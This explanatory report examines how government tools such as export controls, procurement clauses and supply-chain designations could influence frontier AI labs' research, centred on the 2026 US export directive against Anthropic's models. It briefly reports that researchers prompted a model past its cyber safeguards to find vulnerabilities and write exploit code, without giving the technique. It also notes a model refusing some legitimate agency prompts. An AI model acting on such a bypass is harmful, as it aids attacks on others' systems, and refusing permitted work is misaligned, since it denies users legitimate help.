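# Which government instruments can influence the internal research direction of frontier AI labs

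## What research direction means in an AI lab, and how a government tool could change it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Governments already act on these companies by licensing exports, setting terms for public contracts and testing models before release. These measures affect what a lab can sell and to whom. It is less clear whether they also affect what a lab studies next, because it chooses its research well before it has a product to license or test.

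A lab's research direction consists of its decisions about how to divide its compute (the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models), which capabilities to pursue, which training methods to use, whether to use its new models to help build the next ones, and how much safety research to do.

### How a lab makes a model

A trained model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, which anyone with access can copy like a file. Training sets these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then adjusts it toward useful behaviour, such as following instructions or working through a problem in steps. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The lab has to divide its scarce chips among pre-training, post-training and inference.

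Most of the work comes before the training run that produces the released model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks this work into stages. Researchers propose and rank ideas, design experiments, run them, and analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and synthetic data (training material that models generate). At two much smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took about 23% and 12% of this spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculation than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave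 chips idle more often.

The sums have grown since. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the staff's work into engineering (writing code, building infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). AI models now do much of the engineering. By May 2026, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose the goals.

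Staff often use a model long before customers can. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams about working with its Mythos Preview model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic released the model on 7 April, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A lab's use of a model within the company is called internal deployment, whether or not the public can also use the model, and a rule that applies only at public release does not cover it.

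### Who decides

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, formally set OpenAI's research direction. Chen said in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that every one to two months they review and rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. The research staff, about 500 people, learn the priorities partly from who gets compute. Chen said that people try to make "backroom deals" for chips, and that the hardest decisions are about projects the company cannot fund.

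Executives do not have full control, however. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best researchers are so scarce that they have leverage over their employers. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. Their account is evidence of influence over the company's politics, not its choice of research projects. Still, a government that wants a lab to change course has to take into account that the lab's employees can quit.

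### The five research decisions

At the broadest level, labs divide their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's estimate, finds that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity grew about 17-fold over two years, so a shrinking share could still mean far more compute for research.

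Choosing which capabilities to pursue also means dropping some. In 2026 OpenAI shut down video generation and increased its focus on text models. The interviewer in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* described this to Brockman as a shift from consumers toward business customers, a commercial choice with large consequences for research.

OpenAI's decision to train language models to reason is an example of choosing a training method. Chen told Core Memory that existing methods were working well at the time and few people saw why the company should invest in anything else. Such choices can change how much compute a model needs. OpenAI's total research spending was rising, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

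Automated AI research is the use of AI models to develop further models. The degree of automation varies. A lab might use a model only to suggest hypotheses, or it might hand whole projects to teams of AI agents. OpenAI's research heads named an automated researcher as their bigger bet in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025). If each generation of models improves the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The best outside view so far comes from Anthropic's own data. The nonprofit METR examined internal records over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI itself, according to the Associated Press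 report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

A lab's research direction includes how much safety research it does (work on keeping models under control and preventing harm), and on this decision budgets have visibly differed from promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems, 20% of the compute the company had secured by that July. According to Fortune's sources (2024), the team never got close to that amount, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between quarterly budget meetings. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two percentages are shares of different totals,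 so they can't be used to rank the companies.

These decisions constrain one another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that splits its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. In the model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, while taking it from customers does not. A government order for more safety research therefore does not by itself determine whether new capabilities arrive later.

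### The legal object of a tool

A government cannot change Chen's spreadsheet directly. Its powers come from laws, and each law applies to something specific, such as a shipment, a contract, a release or a training run. The thing or event that triggers a tool is the tool's legal object.

Under a 1951 law, the US patent office can issue a secrecy order that stops an inventor from disclosing what is in a patent application if disclosure would harm national security. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) points out that these orders affect little AI research, because researchers put new results online almost at once. If a lab never applies for a patent, the office can't issue an order, however sensitive the research.

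A government tool first affects something like a licence or a contract, because the official has the authority to refuse or cancel it. Any effect on research depends on how the company responds. It could drop the line of research, find other customers, or keep the model for its own staff.

A government tool can target something close to research and still miss most of the research. Suppose a rule applies to training runs above a certain size. By Denain and Wu's figures, about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to something other than the final training runs of released models. Judged by training run size, GPT-5 would also have seemed less significant than GPT-4.5, though it was the newer flagship.

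### Four routes to a research decision

Most bluntly, a law could ban a training method, or require a waiting period before a new model helps build more capable ones. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds of safety rules. The first prescribes features of a technology, the second sets a standard of performance, and the third requires a company to run certain internal processes. The first two are relatively easy to enforce, but the government has to know what to prescribe. Process rules leave that to the company, and so rely on it to act against its financial interest at times. Choosing between these kinds of rules is harder for research, because the government would be prescribing for methods that nobody has tried yet.

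Alternatively, a government can attach a condition to something the lab wants, such as a contract, a grant or a licence. The government's influence then depends on how much the lab wants what is offered and how closely officials follow the work. Fischer and colleagues note that National Science Foundation grants give the government little influence over the recipient, while classified projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, give it a great deal. Bargaining can also turn into open conflict, as it did between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

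A government can make a research decision easier or harder to carry out without the lab's agreement. Visa rules affect whom the lab can hire, and limits on foreign investment affect how it raises money. Subsidised chips would make large experiments cheaper. These tools are hard to aim at particular research, because a lab that suddenly has less compute might cut capability research, but might as easily cut safety research or raise its prices.

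Finally, a government can require information. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting of, among other things, how companies distribute compute and how far they let AI make high-stakes decisions. Anthropic has already made some of this information public in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's share of research, human oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But a report changes research only if somebody acts on it or the lab expects somebody to. Labs also have reasons to withhold information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

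### The tools on the list in 2021, and their use since

In a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University, Fischer and colleagues examined how the US government might use existing law to shape AI for national security. They ranked ten levers from most to least likely to be used. The table adds what triggers each one.

| Lever, in order of likelihood | What triggers it | Likelihood of use, as judged in 2021 |
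|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | A grant or contract | Already in use; more likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | A foreign investment in a US company | Already in use; more likely |
| Export controls | A transfer of controlled technology to foreign places or people | Already in use; more likely |
| Visa vetting | A visa application | In limited use; more plausible |
| Expanded visa pathways | A visa application | Major reform unlikely |
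| Secrecy orders | A patent application | Possible in isolated cases; wide use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
| Prepublication screening | A draft paper that a researcher submits | Unlikely without much greater security concern |
| Defense Production Act | A government demand on a company for national defence | Unlikely without much greater security concern |
| Antitrust enforcement | Anticompetitive conduct or excessive market power | Unlikely for security purposes |
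| "Born secret" doctrine | The creation of information in a listed field | Very unlikely without much greater security concern |

Only the last row is aimed at research itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment it existed, even when a private company had paid for the work. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar rule for AI was highly improbable, and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional.

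The motives in the review are more dated than the tools. Those motives are to strengthen American industry, to weaken or shut out rivals, and to give the government access to technology or insight into it. They do not include slowing or redirecting an American lab for safety.

The US government has since used several of the levers heavily. CSET describes how Congress put billions of dollars into research and chip-making through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, and how the government restricted semiconductor exports to China that October. The ranking was less accurate about the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the government would apply the act to AI, but in October 2023 President Biden issued an order invoking it to make companies report on the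 training of their most powerful models. This use of the information route ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In mid-2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of export controls, voluntary testing and procurement guidelines that the Trump administration applied case by case. It included the mid-2026 export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of the company's newest models. GovAI's 2021 review did not list voluntary testing, because it left out informal influence, and it treated procurement mainly as a way to commission new systems. Much of what the US government now uses to influence AI therefore developed outside the set of tools that GovAI ranked.

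### Five views

People who study these tools disagree about how far they reach and how far they should. Much of the disagreement is about what the law allows and what a regulator can observe. There are five broad positions.

- Existing tools stop short of research. They govern where a model goes, who buys it and when it comes out, and leave the lab free to study what it likes.
- Outside pressure redirects research anyway. Labs anticipate what officials, customers and their own staff will accept, and change their plans without an order.
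- Government should limit research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, for example, want independent auditors to verify how labs use their compute, and a cap on the share that goes to capability research.
- Government should steer research with money. Grants, public computing facilities and state projects can make neglected work worth doing, without banning anything.
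- Government should leave research choices to the labs. On this view officials know too little to choose well, and their mistakes would cost more than the labs' own.

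## The view that existing tools stop short of research: export controls

The case for this view is that every government tool needs a legally defined event to act on, such as a shipment or a sale, and most research decisions involve no such event. When OpenAI's research heads give a project higher priority and more chips, nothing crosses a border or goes to a customer, so an official who thinks the project is dangerous has no license application to deny.

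Refusing the lab something else, such as a licence or a contract, doesn't stop the project either, because the lab still has its staff, chips and models. It can keep using a model for its own research, and may have more compute for research if it no longer serves that model to customers. The lost revenue would hurt in time, but the lab would decide what to cut. A government can therefore do a lab a great deal of harm without gaining any control over what it studies.

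Export controls are a hard test for this argument because one of their rules applies to a lab's own employees. In June 2026 the US government applied that rule to Anthropic.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department power over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. They cover goods, software and technology. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so both a machine and its blueprint can require a licence.

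BIS sorts controlled items into numbered categories on a public list. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the category, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications alongside BIS.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California gives controlled source code to a German engineer on its staff, this counts as an export to Germany. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the company can give them the same code without seeking permission.

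Much then depends on what counts as a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. The rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports.

Commerce can also act against a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally comes before a general rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before publishing a broader restriction. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not require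 approval from the other departments.

### Chips and model weights

For several years after the United States restricted semiconductor exports to China in October 2022, its export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. In December 2024 BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and added 140 names to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Jones (2026), policy lead at Failure-First AI Research, traces the changes that followed.

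In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers and capped chip exports by country. The rule also added closed model weights, which developers do not publish, to the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation", and did not enforce it in the meantime.

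BIS loosened the chip controls in January 2026. It used to refuse licences for AI chips going to China by default, and it now reviews applications case by case. Sellers have to accept outside testing, caps on shipments and controls on remote access. BIS also stopped adding names to its blacklist after October 2025. By July 2026 this was the longest gap between additions since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

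None of these rules governs what an American lab studies. A lab that buys chips for a data centre in Texas exports nothing, so it needs no licence. The chip controls mostly determine how much compute Chinese labs can get, and the resulting scarcity may well have changed research in China. The control on weights affected American labs more directly, but it applied to where copies of a model went. Had it survived, a lab could still have trained any model by any method, but would have needed a licence to put a copy in certain foreign data centres.

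### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations doing defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was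 narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

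Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, as Dawn reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain what those users would do with them. Kessler later told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation, and named CAISI, the federal body that tests frontier models, as the office that makes such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the assessment.

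Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Project Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called the directive "cartoonish". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him asking how a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China could also want to keep Britain from using American models.

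More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter saying the government had overstated the threat. Anthropic's tests supported this claim. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

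Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put at more than 100. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

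| Lutnick's letter | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for both models |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign staff | Licence still needed | Free to use Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Free to use both models |

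### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal grounds. A section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets BIS demand a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a foreign military intelligence user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lawyers who studied the directive found several problems with it.

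The regulation on military intelligence applies to a defined set of countries, but the directive covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this breadth unprecedented but accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services. The directive also treated the models as controlled technology, which must relate to a particular item, but Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that a person would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

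The bigger difficulty is that customers use a model without ever receiving it. They send prompts over the internet and get back answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had long treated cloud software as a service that users can reach from abroad without any export taking place, as it said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. The House probably would not have needed the bill if BIS already had that authority.

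Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* attributes the problem to the design of export law, which deals with separate transfers of an identifiable item. A frontier model is continuously available to anyone with an account, and it is unclear whether the export would be the weights, running the model, or the ability the user gains.

Two arguments could still support the government's position. The first relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of copying its models this way, so giving access to a model might amount to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

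*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests the other theory, that the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item, and the user plainly receives it, which avoids the problem of release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as such and did not mention particular answers, so the theory better fits a directive that Commerce could have written than the one it sent.

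In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties also questioned the procedure, asking whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that is-informed letters have their own, lighter process. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that export law protects the free flow of information. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed.

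Lawyers mostly agree on the point that matters most for research, which is that the case for controlling model weights is much stronger than the case for controlling customers' access. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release. A control on weights would barely affect ordinary customers, who never have access to them, but it would affect a lab's foreign employees.

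### The terms of the withdrawal

Anthropic made promises to get its models back. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June records that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols and standards for current and future model releases. The last promise covers models that Anthropic had not yet built, but it concerns how they are released and doesn't limit their capabilities.

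According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding work. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to share information about new ways around those safeguards quickly and to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

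In one further promise, which does concern research, Anthropic said that it would set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Labs divide staff and compute among their projects, so this promise, unlike pre-release testing, is a research commitment. It is unclear how much the promise changed, because Anthropic gave no figure for the compute and did not say which other work, if any, would get less. Anthropic also described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is difficult to tell what the directive added.

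The largest shift of staff that Anthropic describes came before the letter. In the month before the launch, the company moved people from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against misuse. It may have done so partly with officials in mind, but there was no export control to comply with at the time.

These terms expose a gap in the argument that existing tools stop short of research. A tool's legal object limits what an official can refuse, but not what the official can ask for in return for approval. Commerce had no power to order Anthropic to set compute aside for joint research, but it could keep Fable 5 off the market, and Anthropic offered the compute as part of a settlement. A government that wanted a lab to drop a training method could try the same kind of trade. Judging by the promises that became public, the bargaining in June 2026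 was about cybersecurity and testing.

Commerce can also bargain again, because the letter of 30 June reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing this and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The full terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company has broken one.

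Relations between the administration and Anthropic had improved by September. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the commerce secretary said that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked." Anthropic still warned investors in the prospectus for its public share sale that similar actions could happen again and damage its revenue and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

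The threat applies to other labs too. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab cooperate with a testing scheme that was supposed to be voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools cover only dissemination, so if a lab kept its most capable model for its own staff, BIS could restrict only foreign employees' access to it.

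### Foreign staff inside the lab

The directive covered all foreign employees, including Anthropic's own. From 12 June, an Anthropic researcher on a work visa could not lawfully use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 unless the company obtained a licence. Colleagues with citizenship or permanent residency could still use both models. The restriction on foreign staff lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

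Export rules about who may use a model are the main exception, and a serious one, to the claim that export controls do not affect research inside the lab. AI research consists largely of testing models, retraining them, studying their internal workings and using them to write code for the next experiment, so these rules also limit who may do that research. If a lab's experts in some area are mostly foreign, such a rule could stop a project in that area even if it doesn't mention the project.

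The effect would also grow as labs automate more of their research. An employee who loses access to the newest model loses some of the extra output that Anthropic's research staff reported with Mythos Preview. The loss is smaller than the reported gain because the fallback in June was Opus 4.8, which is much better than no AI.

Little is documented about how the directive affected Anthropic's internal work. The company confirmed that the directive applied to its foreign employees. Two weeks later, Lutnick specifically exempted them for Mythos 5 in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic has not said how many people lost access, which projects slowed down, or whether it applied for licences. It has not reported that anyone left because of the directive.

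Commentators made much bolder predictions. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and that in the long run it would make foreign talent very hard to recruit. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. A security executive told Bloomberg Government that broad restrictions could "fracture teams" at technology companies with employees from many countries (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*). Ball speculated that some people worried about AI risk, perhaps including Anthropic staff, might welcome the directive because it would slow AI down.

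The repair work, at least, went better than Rozenshtein feared. Anthropic trained the new classifier, and CAISI tested it, within 18 days. Either enough of the people needed for the work were citizens or permanent residents, or the work did not depend much on access to the restricted models. The exemption for Mythos 5 may have helped near the end, since Mythos 5 runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5.

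There is no sign of a lasting slowdown either. METR's October estimate showed Anthropic's progress speeding up. However, an estimate that broad could easily miss a two-week interruption in June, and it doesn't account for people who chose not to apply for a job. If there was any damage, I would expect it to appear in recruitment and to take longer than a few months to show.

Commerce could take the deemed-export rule further than it did in June. Mayer Brown notes that a lab might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems, on a broad reading of the directive. The firm also suggests that BIS could use a temporary category on its list to publish a general control, once it has identified which technical features of a model concern it. If frontier models became controlled items, the know-how for training them might count as controlled technology, and a lab would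 then need a licence before teaching a new training method to a foreign employee. A team of citizens and permanent residents could still use the same method on the same model without a licence.

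## The view that existing tools stop short of research: government contracts and security designations

A procurement condition is a term that a supplier must accept to sell to the government, so unlike an export control, it binds only companies that want the sale. It covers the product that an agency buys, while the contract lasts. A lab that dislikes the condition can turn down the contract, or make a separate version for the government and leave its other models unchanged.

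Anthropic makes a set of models for the US military called Claude Gov, which the military has used since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The public Claude has a safeguard that can intervene when it detects a harmful request, while Claude Gov's safeguard only records a risk score that Anthropic cannot see. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judgment in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon.

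### Conditions on the AI that agencies buy

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. A model must be "truth-seeking", meaning accurate, objective and open about uncertainty, and it must be ideologically neutral. The neutrality principle comes closer to governing how models are trained, because it bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers. But the order allows such judgments if the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can be open about them by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question.

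So a lab could often comply by writing a different system prompt for federal customers. If the slant came from training and no prompt could remove it, the lab would have to retrain only the version it sells to agencies.

The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. Agencies have to write the two principles into their contracts and collect basic documents from suppliers, such as an acceptable use policy and a model summary. They can also ask how the lab trained the model and tested it for bias. Most of this is paperwork about a finished product. The financial threat is also modest, since an agency whose supplier's model breaks the terms can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

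Other clauses govern how the government may use a model. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to include "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services. A lab can accept that clause without changing the model. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its contracts, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

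In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause that would also bar AI systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' discretionary policies. This would reach further into the model, since labs train many refusals into it during post-training and might need a version with fewer of them. Anthropic dealt with a small case of this kind in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The company worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the agency's work, while other customers kept the ordinary model.

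A lab might choose to change both versions because maintaining two is too much trouble, but an agency could not hold it in breach of contract for keeping them separate.

### How much the government buys

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement, averaging at most $100 million a year, could account for at most about 0.7% of it. The share was smaller for OpenAI, whose revenue was running above $20 billion a year. Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first, because Anthropic and OpenAI offered them their models for $1 in August 2025.

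A lab that cared only about these sales could easily refuse a condition that interfered with its research. But the government's suppliers also buy AI. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures against it in 2026 would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and cut that year's total revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made this estimate to support its lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns about the measures. One partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

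The government's influence over a lab therefore depends less on its own purchases than on what it can stop its contractors from buying.

### What a supply-chain risk designation forbids

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from government contracts or limits its role in them. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, which define the danger differently and require challenges to be filed in different courts.

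| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
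| Effect on Anthropic | No supplying of national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | No use of its models by contractors on defence contracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026 |

A designation under either law leaves the company free to train and study any model it likes. Section 3252 does not let the defense secretary bar a company from selling to other agencies, or require contractors to stop using its products in work unrelated to national security systems. An aircraft maker with defense contracts, for example, could still use Claude for payroll.

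Contractors may be more cautious than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether. For a large company, dropping them may be simpler than proving that no employee used Claude on a defence contract.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

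Before the dispute, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those restrictions were in force.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

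Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

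On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal papers followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

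Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic, and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an armed conflict, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). MeriTalk reported that contractors still could not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

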